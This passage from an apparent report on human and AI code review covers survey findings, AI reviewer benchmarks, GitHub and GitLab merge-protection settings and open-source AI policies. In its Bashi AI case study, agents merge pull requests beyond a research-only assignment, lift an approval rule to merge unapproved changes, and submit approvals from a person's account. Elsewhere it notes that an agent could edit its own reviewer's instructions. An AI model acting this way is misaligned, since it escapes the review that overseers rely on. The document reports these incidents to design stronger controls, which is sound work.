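Respondents treated human and AI authorship most differently for refactoring, which changes the structure of code but should preserve its behaviour. If the automated checks had passed, 52.3 per cent would probably accept a human-written refactoring without asking for more explanation, but only 19.7 per cent would do so for an AI-written one. This caution is reasonable because a refactoring can change behaviour that no test covers. For low-risk cleanup, the figures were 86.2 per cent for human-written changes and 73.6 per cent for AI-written ones.

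In the companion paper on the same survey, Rahman and colleagues asked what reviewers do when they remain unsure about a change. For AI-written code, 43.9 per cent said they would block approval, compared with 19.4 per cent for human-written code. Respondents were also more likely to say that working through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve AI-written code (55.2 per cent, against 28.5 per cent for human-written code).

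These are self-reports. The question about human-written code always came first, and in the refactoring comparison the question about AI-written code put more emphasis on explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat those differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. However, respondents did not want to shut out AI-assisted newcomers. When they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not follow it up, 55.6 per cent would ask the newcomer to show they understood the change, and only 12.6 per cent would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output.

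### Why reviewers miss defects

Large changes are harder to review well. Farrag cites a Microsoft study by Bosu and colleagues in which the share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files. That share rose during a reviewer's first year, which suggests that familiarity with the code helps. In a 2026 experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling a revision as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect.

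Long queues put pressure on reviewers to read less carefully, since that is the quickest way to clear a queue. In the survey, 77.8 per cent of respondents had seen an increase in the number of pull requests needing review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. If a team can review 20 pull requests a day and receives 25, then after four working weeks 100 are waiting and a new one waits five days. By then, the main branch has changed and the submitter may have forgotten the details. Farrag cites research that links reviewers' workload to the quality of their reviews.

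A fluent description of a change can hide how little the submitter knows about it. Before language models, writing a clear description took some understanding of the change, so reviewers could treat it as a sign of care. An agent can now write one for code that nobody has read. If the agent misunderstood the request, a reviewer who reads the description first may also check the code against that misunderstanding rather than the request itself.

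Reviewers' expectations of AI affect what they look for. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 of the 32 participants changed their criteria when code was labelled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and looked for problems of quality or consistency. One test manager paid little attention to the labelled code unless there was time to spare. Participants who trusted AI less expected more logical errors. In a workshop on reviewing AI-written changes, described in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), participants cast 17 votes to mark difficulties as dangerous, and 12 of them went to trust.

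Labelling code as AI-written may still help reviewers. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues with 28 students, telling participants that a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved performance. Both this task and Singh's were much smaller than a typical review. The share of bugs that reviewers catch in whole pull requests is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many bugs a real pull request contains.

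### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is usually a coding agent instructed to review code rather than write it. It receives the diff, the pull request's title and description, and a copy of the repository. It then searches for related code, reads it, sometimes runs code, and writes a list of findings that the code host can post as comments.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded what ten models did at each step of a review. Most runs began by displaying the diff or the project's history. Reading and searching accounted for 75 per cent of the steps, and running code for 8 per cent. AI reviewers therefore rely mostly on reading, much as people do, although they could test more of the problems they suspect.

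*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that an AI reviewer found by running the code. The Python library cattrs converts plain data into typed objects, and developers can register their own conversion functions, called hooks. An agent running on GPT-5.5 added a way to keep the valid fields when others fail to convert. It wrote in its working notes that the new code would still call registered hooks. The reviewer tested this by registering a hook that always returned 999. The existing function returned 999, but the new one returned 1, so it had ignored the hook.

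Luo and colleagues used 339 diffs to measure how much it helps a reviewer to see the coding agent's trajectory, the record of its messages, commands and results. They compared each diff with a reference solution and had a model write comments on the problems this revealed, 882 in all. Reviewers running on GPT-5.6 Sol raised 23.0 per cent of those problems with only the diff and the repository, 25.9 per cent when they also had the full trajectory, and 30.4 per cent with a condensed map that linked the agent's claims to evidence. The model therefore missed most of the problems it had identified when it had the reference solution. The same model wrote the reference comments and did the reviewing, so people might have chosen different problems.

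### How many known bugs AI reviewers catch

Bugs that people confirmed in real projects provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from 1,000 such bugs in 98 popular GitHub repositories. Human reviewers caught half of them before the merge, and developers reported and fixed the rest afterwards. An AI reviewer received each repository as it stood at the time, without being told that the change contained a bug. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether any of the reviewer's first five findings described the bug. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable.

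| Model | Caught, of bugs people found before merge | Caught, of bugs people found after merge | Average findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |

Claude Opus 5 found 64.2 per cent of the bugs, all of which had reached the main branch despite whatever review their pull requests received. Its reviews cost about three dollars each on average. This result is the strongest evidence that AI review can beat human review on some defects, but some of the pull requests may have had only a cursory human review, so careful reviewers might have caught some of the same bugs.

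Averaged over both groups, the catch rate rose from 47.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 71.9 per cent with Claude Opus 5 in July. Much of the gain came from Claude Opus 5 making almost three times as many findings per review. If only the first finding in each review is counted, the rate rose from 36 to 42 per cent. The study did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

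Yang and colleagues also report that people alone would catch 50 per cent of the bugs, and people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1 per cent. Neither figure measures how good people are at review, because the researchers chose the bugs so that people had caught half of them. The combined figure adds the 64.2 per cent of the other half that the model caught. The benchmark also excludes bugs that nobody ever found.

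AI reviewers shared some weaknesses with people. They missed more bugs in larger diffs and in diffs that mixed several kinds of change. They were also much more likely to catch a bug that was visible in the diff than one that required knowledge of other files or the project. On 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company, performance was up to 25.5 per cent lower than on public code. Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the diff (22.8 per cent, against 46.1 per cent of the public ones), but this explained only a fifth of the gap. Models may also have seen some of the public bugs and their fixes during training, which could not have happened with the private code.

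The six strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 per cent of runs but described the bug correctly in only 56.2 per cent. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was meant to do, but the condition did something else and every model accepted it.

Human reviewers did better than AI reviewers on maintainability, and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers collected the bugs. Minor faults that get through review may never be reported, so the bugs that people appear to have missed would tend to be serious. The human advantage on maintainability fits the older finding that many of the problems reviewers catch are ones that would make the code harder for others to work with later.

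### False alarms

CRBugBench doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and a catch rate means little without one, because a reviewer that flags everything would catch every bug. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings for each known bug, and the findings that didn't match a known bug may have been real problems, trivial remarks or mistakes.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers accepted only about 1 per cent of buggy benchmark programs but rejected 14 to 16 per cent of correct ones, depending on the instructions. With error rates like these, a rejection is more likely to be wrong when the author writes fewer buggy programs. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, a reviewer that rejects 16 per cent of correct programs would reject all or nearly all of the 10 buggy ones and about 14 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong. If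 40 of every 100 are buggy, only about a fifth of its rejections would be wrong.

This is a large improvement on early 2025, when *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that GPT-4o judged the correctness of AI-written code accurately 68.5 per cent of the time. But the programs in both that test and the newer benchmark are far simpler to judge than a change to a real project.

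In the 300 projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5 per cent of those from people. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that somebody had replied to. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7 per cent of them, but in another 24.0 per cent the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI reviewer had probably found a real problem. AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions as people did, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted ones. Developers also had to sort through some 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt.

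Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) blamed incorrect AI comments on missing project knowledge (32 per cent) or on code or documentation outside the pull request (28 per cent). More than half gave the AI reviewer instructions specific to their repository or team. Such instructions could help an AI reviewer recognise the `parse_date` convention in the library project, which it might otherwise mistake for a coincidence.

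AI comments can also direct people's attention to the wrong things. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more severe ones, and saved no time. A developer who reads six AI findings first may spend the whole review on them. Reading the diff before the findings would reduce that risk.

### Whether AI reviewers are independent of the author

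A second check adds most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose tests let through 20 per cent of wrong diffs and an AI reviewer misses 30 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, only 6 per cent of wrong diffs get past both. If the reviewer misses everything the tests miss, 20 per cent still get through.

The clearest concern is an agent that reviews its own work. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, but in 94 per cent of them the same agent had written the code. The experiment by Ahmed and colleagues described earlier shows how this can fail, since a model that misread a bug report often repeated the misreading in both its code and its test. Starting a fresh session for the review removes the model's memory of writing the code, but not its habits or gaps in knowledge.

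CRBugBench can't show how serious this is, because its changes date back to 2015 and many are from before coding agents existed. It does give evidence on whether repeated reviews catch different bugs. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed 51 per cent of the bugs found after merge. If misses were independent, five reviews would together miss only about 3 per cent. When Yang and colleagues had an agent combine five reviews into one list, it still missed 46 per cent. The agent may have dropped some correct findings, but a difference this large suggests that the reviews mostly missed the same bugs.

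Mixing models from two companies did not help either. Three reviews from different models, combined in the same way, caught 52.8 per cent of these bugs, compared with 53.6 per cent for three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol. Using a different model therefore doesn't guarantee an independent review.

Reviewers can also miss the same bugs because they lack the same information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five functions each, including some whose bugs were visible only to someone who knew a professional convention. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although passing either limit should have been enough. Across four models from three families, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A person who didn't know the convention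 could also miss the maintenance bug, but an aircraft engineer would probably see it at once.

Teams can therefore make a review more independent by giving the reviewer something the author did not have, such as the original conversation with the librarians or a list of cases written before anyone saw the code. Reviewers need to be more careful with the agent's explanation of its own work. In the Selenium task, the models accepted a claim from the agent as evidence and missed the bug, while the AI reviewer in the cattrs review tested the agent's claim and found a bug.

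## How merge-protection rules stop unapproved changes

A merge-protection rule is a condition that a change must meet before the code host allows it into a protected branch. A team that wants a person to review an agent's changes can use such a rule to make the host refuse unapproved merges, even if the agent attempts them. Telling the agent not to merge works only if the agent follows the instruction.

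Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes the use of written instructions and technical controls at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software and whose three engineers work largely through coding agents. On 19 August 2026, an agent assigned only to research and report back merged two pull requests and opened a new one to replace another. The team learned of this from a routine query rather than from the agent's report. Over 17 days in September and October, the team wrote 45 corrections into files for later agents to read. Three were backed by a technical mechanism and seven by a partial one, while the other 35 were only text.

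GitHub keeps its merge-protection rules in rulesets or in the older branch protection rules. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time. GitLab divides its rules between protected branches and merge request approval settings. GitHub's rules are free for public repositories but require a paid plan for private ones. GitLab's approval settings also require a paid plan.

### A bot's pull request at the gate

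Suppose a bot account on GitHub opens the pull request for the date import in the library example, and the team has turned on all the common rules.

The team requires a pull request for every change, so the bot cannot push commits straight to the main branch. Without this rule, any account with write access could change the main branch before anyone reviewed the diff. GitHub also blocks force pushes by default, which overwrite a branch's history and can remove other people's commits or add unapproved ones. Requiring approval is a separate setting from requiring a pull request, as GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* explains, and without it a bot with write access could merge its own pull request.

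Next, the required checks must pass, so a diff that fails the tests can't be merged. But a branch that passes can still break the main branch. If a colleague renames `parse_date` while the bot's branch still calls it by the old name, both branches may pass separately and fail once combined. GitHub's strict setting prevents this by requiring the bot's branch to include the latest main branch. In busy projects, a merge queue prevents it by testing each pull request together with the main branch and all the pull requests ahead of it. Both methods rely on the tests, so they miss any fault that no test covers.

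The team also requires one approval, so the bot cannot merge alone. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, reviewers need write permission for their approvals to count. A reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge until they approve. If that reviewer is away, anyone with write permission can dismiss their review, unless the team has restricted who may do so. If the rule specifies only the number of approvals, the approval can come from a colleague who has never worked on imports.

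Code-owner approval addresses that problem. The team lists paths and their owners in a file called CODEOWNERS, and the host requires an owner's approval for any change to those paths. For `imports/`, the owners might be the two developers who know the spreadsheet formats. Approval from one owner is enough, even if the file names two teams for a path. The rule also depends on which files the diff changes. If an agent writes a second date parser in `imports/loans.py` without changing `common/dates.py`, GitHub does not ask the owner of the date code, who is most likely to notice the duplicate.

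If the bot pushes another commit after a reviewer has approved, GitHub can cancel the approval so that someone has to review the new version, but the team has to turn this setting on. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a guide from an open-source security foundation, warns that without this setting, unreviewed code can reach the main branch by mistake or because an attacker adds it just before the merge. GitLab removes approvals after new commits by default. It compares a fingerprint of the old and new changes, so it can keep an approval when a developer only moves the branch onto a newer version of main.

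Reviewers have to spend time renewing cancelled approvals. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of the 332 pull requests merged after the team began working under its approval rule in late September. Of these cancellations, 51 followed a rewrite of the branch's history, 29 followed an update from the main branch, and only 26 followed ordinary new commits. One engineer told Manji that approving again when the diff had not changed took "close to zero effort". However, a reviewer who is used to re-approving at a glance may not notice when the diff has changed.

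Even if a team cancels old approvals, a developer can correct a line on the bot's branch and then approve a pull request that includes their own work. A further rule addresses this by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push. If a team uses this rule without cancelling old approvals, only one reviewer needs to have seen the final version, and the others may have approved an earlier one. GitHub describes this as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, and considers cancellation safer for teams worried that someone will add code to an approved pull request.

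The team can also block a merge until someone has marked every comment as resolved. This keeps a reviewer's question from getting lost, but someone can mark it resolved without dealing with it. The rule also doesn't enforce conditions that a reviewer writes into an approval. In October an engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone follow up with a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix. If the engineer had requested changes instead, GitHub would have blocked both merges.

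Once every condition is met, a person can merge the change or the host can merge it automatically. A merge queue waits for the same conditions. For an automatic merge, the host also checks the permissions of whoever set it up. *Why Dependabot auto-merge fails on protected branches (and how to fix it)* (Claerhout, 2026) describes a script that approved routine library updates but could not turn on automatic merging, because only listed accounts could push to the branch and the script's bot account was not listed.

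### Whose approval counts

All these rules refer to accounts, so whether a second person must approve the agent's change before it reaches the main branch depends on which account authored the change and which accounts may approve it.

| How the agent's change arrives | Author on the host | Can the person who asked for it give the required approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer submits it from their own account | The developer | No on GitHub, and not by default on GitLab |
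| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent opens it | Copilot, with the developer as co-author of the commits | No |
| Another agent opens it from its own bot account | The bot | Yes, unless the team's rules prevent it |

GitHub restricts its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, more than it restricts other companies' bots. According to GitHub's page on the agent's risks, the agent can push to only one branch and cannot mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if the repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked for the change does not count, so somebody else must approve it. A developer who works alone and requires one approval would therefore have nobody to approve the agent's changes. If the repository requires no approvals, the developer can merge them without anyone else's review.

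Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent called Charlie, advises customers to require one approval from a team that contains only people. It describes this as a GitHub control that the customer configures, not a product guarantee. The rule does not exclude the person who gave Charlie the task, so that person's approval is enough if they belong to the team. A customer that always wants someone other than the requester to approve could require two approvals from the team, since the requester can give only one.

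On GitLab, the author of a merge request cannot approve it by default, but anyone who has added commits to it can. If a bot opens a merge request and a developer then rewrites half of it, the developer can still approve it. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes an option to prevent this and a gap in that option. When someone rebases another person's branch, which means replaying its commits on top of newer code, Git records whoever did the rebase as the committer of all of them. The original committer may then be able to approve the merge request.

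A bot's approval can also count. Manji points out that on GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, which is separate from the coding agent, only comments by default. Since 1 September 2026, administrators can let its approvals count towards the required number and limit them to certain file paths, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). New commits cancel its approval just as they cancel a person's.

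GitHub (2026) announced in August that the same reviewer can automatically review pull requests from bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub says that a person must review and merge the cloud agent's work, but its announcement of Copilot approvals doesn't exclude pull requests that the cloud agent wrote. A team that switches on these approvals can't assume that the required approval came from a person. It could come from an AI made by the same company as the AI that wrote the code, which raises the doubts about independence described earlier.

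The surest remedy is to require approval from a named team that has only people as members. GitHub made its required reviewer rule generally available in February 2026. A ruleset can name up to 15 teams and set, for each one, the files it covers and the number of approvals required, from zero to ten. A setting of zero only notifies the team. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two approvals from the security team for any change to authentication files. The rule works only in repositories that an organisation owns, because personal accounts have no teams. Under the older branch protection rules, a project can get the same effect by naming the human-only team in CODEOWNERS as the owner of every file and requiring code-owner approval.

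This still fails if an agent has a person's login or access token, because GitHub cannot distinguish the agent from the person. GitLab partly addresses this problem with a setting that can require approvers to enter their password or sign in again through the company's login system. An agent with only an access token would not have the password. The setting is meant for industries whose rules require electronic signatures.

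Copilot cloud agent has signed its commits since April 2026. The signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody altered it afterwards, and the co-author line names the developer. Both help with tracing code, but neither records whether anyone approved the change.

### Weak points and the settings that close them

GitHub and GitLab document several ways in which a gate can be weaker than it looks.

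| Weak point | Setting that closes it |
|---|---|
| GitHub's older branch protection exempts administrators by default | Turn on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" |
| A ruleset can exempt roles, teams, apps and single accounts | Keep the bypass list empty wherever approval is required |
| Apps with administrator rights can always push to a branch under the older rules | Give agents write access at most |
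| Any account with write access can report the result of a check | Name the app that the result must come from |
| Any account with write access can dismiss a blocking review | Restrict who can dismiss reviews |
| A pull request can change the files that define the checks | Require a human team's approval for `.github/workflows/` |
| GitLab users can override approval rules on a single merge request | Turn on "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests" |

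Bypass lists tend to grow for practical reasons. In 2025, GitHub disabled Copilot's coding agent in any repository with a rule the agent could not follow, such as one requiring signed commits. GitHub therefore let teams exempt the agent from chosen rulesets (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). The agent now signs its commits, so a team that exempted it for that reason can remove the exemption. An exemption applies to a whole ruleset, so it is safer to keep approval requirements in a separate ruleset with no exemptions. Since May 2026, teams have also been able to exempt individual users and service accounts, which makes it easier to add one account for a single job and forget about it.

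Workflow files need protection because they define what the automated checks do, so a diff that edits one may weaken a check it has to pass. When GitHub (2025) introduced approval by specific teams, its illustration showed a rule that required two approvals for workflow files.

The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too, because an unreviewed edit could remove a sensitive path's owner from the review of every later pull request. Files that instruct an AI reviewer also need an owner. Copilot code review reads its instructions from the branch under review, not the main branch. GitHub explains that this lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an agent change the instructions for the review of its own pull request. A team that lets Copilot's approvals count should require a person's approval for changes to those files.

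### A complete configuration for the library project

*Branch protection rules*, from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), lists every setting that the agency's teams must use on GitHub and GitLab. The configuration below starts from those settings and adds a human-only team and protected files. It assumes that an organisation owns the library project and that the developers use Copilot cloud agent.

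1. The rules cover the main branch and every release branch, and no account is exempt.
2. Nobody can delete these branches or force-push to them.
3. Every change needs a pull request.
4. The unit tests, type checker and linter must pass on a branch that includes the latest main branch, and GitHub accepts their results only from the app that runs them.
5. The security scan must finish without a serious warning.
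6. One member of a team called `library-reviewers`, which contains only people, must approve every change.
7. Two members must approve changes to workflow files, CODEOWNERS or any file that instructs an AI agent or reviewer.
8. GitHub cancels approvals when the diff changes, and someone other than the last person to push must approve the latest version.
9. Somebody must resolve every comment, and only the lead developer can dismiss a blocking review.
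10. Agents cannot change these rules or use a developer's login, and Copilot's own approvals stay switched off.

If a developer asks Copilot to edit a workflow file, two other team members must approve the change, so the team needs at least three people. A smaller team could lower the number of approvals in rule 7 to one.

UKHSA tells its teams to block all direct pushes to protected branches in GitLab and let only maintainers merge. Every merge request needs at least one approval, and all jobs in the automated pipeline must pass. The library team should also stop anyone who added commits to a merge request from approving it, and make sure nobody can change the approval rules for individual merge requests.

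### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

The work of Manji, the company's technical lead, shows the difference enforcement makes when agents do most of the merging. He ran many Claude Code sessions at once, almost all through his own GitHub account, which had administrator rights. Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests. Agents were involved in at least 229 of them, and probably 657.

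The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its clients' data. It chose to show that an account other than the author's had approved each change and that a required test had passed. Manji wrote a program that checked whether the approval and the passing test both came before each merge and applied to the exact version merged. The table leaves out automatic library updates.

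| Period in 2026 | State of the gate | Merges | With prior approval and test on the merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October | Enforcement switched off for single merges | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October, into the main branch | Enforcement on | 263 | 263 (100%) |

In the first period the test had usually passed, but 264 merges had no approval from anyone other than the author. On 25 September one agent session extended the rule to administrators, and another lifted it about an hour later. Agents then merged nine pull requests before restoring it. They could change the rule because the account they used to write code also controlled the rules. In the second period the team switched enforcement off for individual merges, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure for fixing security problems.

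On 1 October, with enforcement off, a script merged four pull requests that had not passed the required test. The test had failed on three and had not started on the fourth, but the script misread GitHub's summary of the checks and recorded all four as passing. Nothing else was in place to block them. The changes may have been harmless, since the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch. But the script would have merged them even if they had caused the failure.

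Two weeks later, the gate kept unapproved changes out of the main branch. An agent had split a website redesign into eight pull requests, each built on the one before. It merged the upper seven into one another in 58 seconds, six of them with outdated approvals and before their tests had begun. The gate did not cover these working branches. When the combined change of 1,325 lines reached the pull request for the main branch, GitHub cancelled the engineer's earlier approval. The agent could merge only after the engineer approved the new version and the test passed on it.

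Required approval also gave reviewers a chance to find faults that the automated checks had missed. Shortly after the study period, an engineer reviewing an agent's pull request ran a new test five times, and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated run. The fault was fixed before the merge.

The perfect score in the last period does not show that a person approved every merge. For 71 of the 263 merges, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and agent sessions submitted all 71 of those approvals. Manji had made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which. In 57 of the 71 cases, the code also showed signs that an agent had worked on it. An auditor would see each of these as a change that one person wrote and another approved.

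Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and requiring approval from code owners who are all people. The company had not yet done this when he wrote, so his study does not test it. The study covers one small team, and he directed the agents he examined. He had session transcripts only from his own computer, so agents may have submitted some of the other engineers' approvals too.

### Whether approval is the final line of defence

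A completed gate proves that an authorised account approved this version of the diff, but not that anyone understood it. One Bashi engineer has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to post the review. When asked to rate whether they had read and understood every changed line, the engineer answered three out of five. The host would record the same approval if the engineer had read every line carefully.

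Requiring approval for a merge cannot prevent any harm done earlier, when automated checks run the agent's code, sometimes with access to the project's passwords and keys. By default, GitHub does not start these checks on Copilot cloud agent's pull requests until a person with write access has looked at the code and pressed a button. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement to get test results sooner, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

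Teams can also add checks around deployment. At Bashi AI, code reaches customers only after a further pull request from the main branch to a production branch, which has its own gate. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had passed that gate. GitHub can require a successful trial deployment before the merge. According to Manji, Anthropic now runs its automated tests after merging and before deployment. The merge record then doesn't show whether the tests passed, so a team that works this way also needs a rule at deployment.

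After that, a team can release in stages and roll back if something goes wrong. The library group could give the new spreadsheet import to one library for a week and return to the old version if staff there reported rejected files. This limits the damage from a mistake that every reviewer missed, provided someone notices it. A rollback restores the old code but not the data. If the import had stored wrong due dates for a week, the librarians would still have to correct each loan, and borrowers would already have received the wrong reminders.

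## Approval rules in open-source projects, companies and standards

A code host can enforce almost any approval rule, but each team has to decide what to require. The rules in open-source projects mostly apply to the person who submits AI-written code. Company rules and security standards focus more on who approves the code, and they differ on whether the approver has to be a person.

### AI policies in open-source projects

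Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found rules on contributors' use of AI in 118 of them. A few months later, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies by hand, 245 of them from the 2,000 most-starred repositories and 36 from other well-known projects and organisations.

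| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 118 | 281 |
| Allow AI-assisted code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Discourage AI (first study) or forbid it for code (second) | 22% | 14.9% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require human involvement (second study: a high level) | 74% | 67.3% |

There is no sign in these figures that open source is turning against AI. But the rise from 78 to 83.3 per cent is weak evidence that projects are becoming more permissive, because the second study covers more projects and uses different categories. For example, the social network Mastodon does not generally encourage AI-assisted contributions. The first study counted this as discouraging AI, while the second had no such category and counted only outright bans.

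The percentages are also shares of policies, not of projects. The researchers found a policy in only 12 per cent of the 2,000 repositories in the second study. Most of these popular projects therefore either have no special rule for AI-written code or keep one where the researchers didn't look.

These policies require human involvement from the contributor, who typically has to understand the change, test it and answer questions about it. The maintainers then decide whether to merge it, as they would with any other change. Under the policy of uv, the Python package manager, contributors remain responsible for the code they publish, while the maintainers write that "we are responsible for any code we merge and release".

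Some policies also restrict the use of AI in code review. In the second study, 27.8 per cent banned AI from communication, which includes comments and code reviews, and 13.9 per cent allowed it. Two of the policy revisions that Hora and colleagues examined added rules for AI-generated reviews.

Disclosure rules vary so much that an agent can't follow the same one in every project. Apache Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, asks for a line such as "Co-Authored-By" in the commit message. Requests, a Python library for web access, requires contributors to remove any such line that credits an AI. RustPython asks contributors for a line that begins "Assisted-by" and names the tool and model, and it forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add by default. The Linux kernel project recently stopped requiring model names, to avoid giving software companies free advertising.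 The SWE-CC results showed that agents often leave out required AI disclosures.

### From a ban to a responsible contributor

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest policies, banning all content from language models, "whether it be code or prose". Fifteen of the 281 policies forbid AI for every kind of contribution. NLnet Labs, which makes software for the internet's address system, requires a human author for all code and documentation. A ban lets maintainers reject an AI-written change without judging its quality, but they have to recognise it first, and a contributor can remove the visible signs that an agent was used.

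Mastodon's policy is less strict. The project prefers that contributors not use AI but allows it, and a contributor who does is "the sole party responsible for the contribution". Oracle's GraalVM, which compiles and runs programs in several languages, has a similar rule for any AI-assisted part of a change.

Rust-analyzer, a tool that code editors use to analyze Rust programs, allows contributions made with AI but requires a human who understands the result. It also forbids autonomous agents from opening pull requests or issues. A developer can still submit an agent's code from their own account after checking it. The maintainers say they require a human because of the "foundational nature" of their projects. A fault in such a tool affects everyone who builds on it.

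Gemini Voyager, a browser extension, does not require contributors to understand every line an agent wrote. Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, welcomes AI-written pull requests and asks for the prompts or session logs if possible. Logs give the reviewer some of the information an author would normally provide. Only three of the 281 policies allow such low human involvement.

Some policies apply only to "substantial" or "significant" AI use, and contributors have to guess what counts. The policy of the game engine Godot is more precise. It takes into account the complexity of the code, the contributor's experience and the risk of merging it, and presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise. A line count is easy to apply but misses some of the problems described earlier. For example, the diff with the duplicate date parser changes only seven lines,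 so it would be presumed trivial.

### Why projects restrict AI contributions

The most common complaint about AI-written code is the time it takes to review. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the rules of 67 prominent projects and observed that review takes no less effort when code becomes easier to generate. The photo-storage project Immich asks people not to open pull requests written by a language model because such code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, encourages AI use but warns that models without proper guidance can produce changes that look correct but have major flaws.

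Projects have other reasons too. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Robles and German that found concerns about accountability, legal risk and newcomers losing chances to learn. Two of the revisions in the study of 281 policies barred AI from working on issues that were labelled as easy and came with instructions. Projects often set such issues aside for beginners, and an agent could quickly resolve them all without bringing in any new contributors.

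ClickHouse, a database, treats AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard, and does not require contributors to disclose it. Electron, a framework for desktop apps, encourages disclosure because it helps reviewers, and promises not to use disclosures to police which tools contributors use. That promise matters because people have little reason to disclose AI use if doing so gets their work rejected.

Most of the stated penalties for low-quality AI submissions are blunt. Hora and colleagues recorded 188 countermeasures, of which 91 were closing pull requests with little or no review, 39 were banning or blocking users, and 26 were refusing autonomous agents. Ghostty, a terminal program, blocks future contributions from people who submit bad, clearly AI-generated work and adds them to a public list that other projects can use. Vitest, a testing tool, labels pull requests that seem fully automated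 and closes them after three days unless a real person replies.

Several rules work only if the agent reads and follows them. Under the policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, autonomous agents must stop and remove the project from their list of targets. An agent that never opens the policy file won't see this instruction. PocketBase, a small database program, temporarily let only existing collaborators open pull requests. This restriction works whether or not an agent reads the rules, but it also excludes careful newcomers.

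There is little evidence on the effects of these policies. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews, but this may be because well-run projects are more likely to write a policy. Rahman and colleagues also cite Afroz and others, who estimate that the merge rate of one-time contributors is 18 per cent lower than it would have been without the pressure from AI-generated contributions. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of worse submissions from that of stricter treatment.

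AI policies change quickly, so contributors should check them each time they submit work. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy. Projects created 84 of these files in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. Most of the revisions with a clear explanation tightened or clarified the rules, but the NetBox project, which develops a tool for documenting networks, replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents.

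### How much human approval companies require

Companies rarely publish their approval rules in comparable detail. Google has said that engineers approve its AI-generated code, but that could mean either that a second person reads every change or only that the submitter accepted the agent's work.

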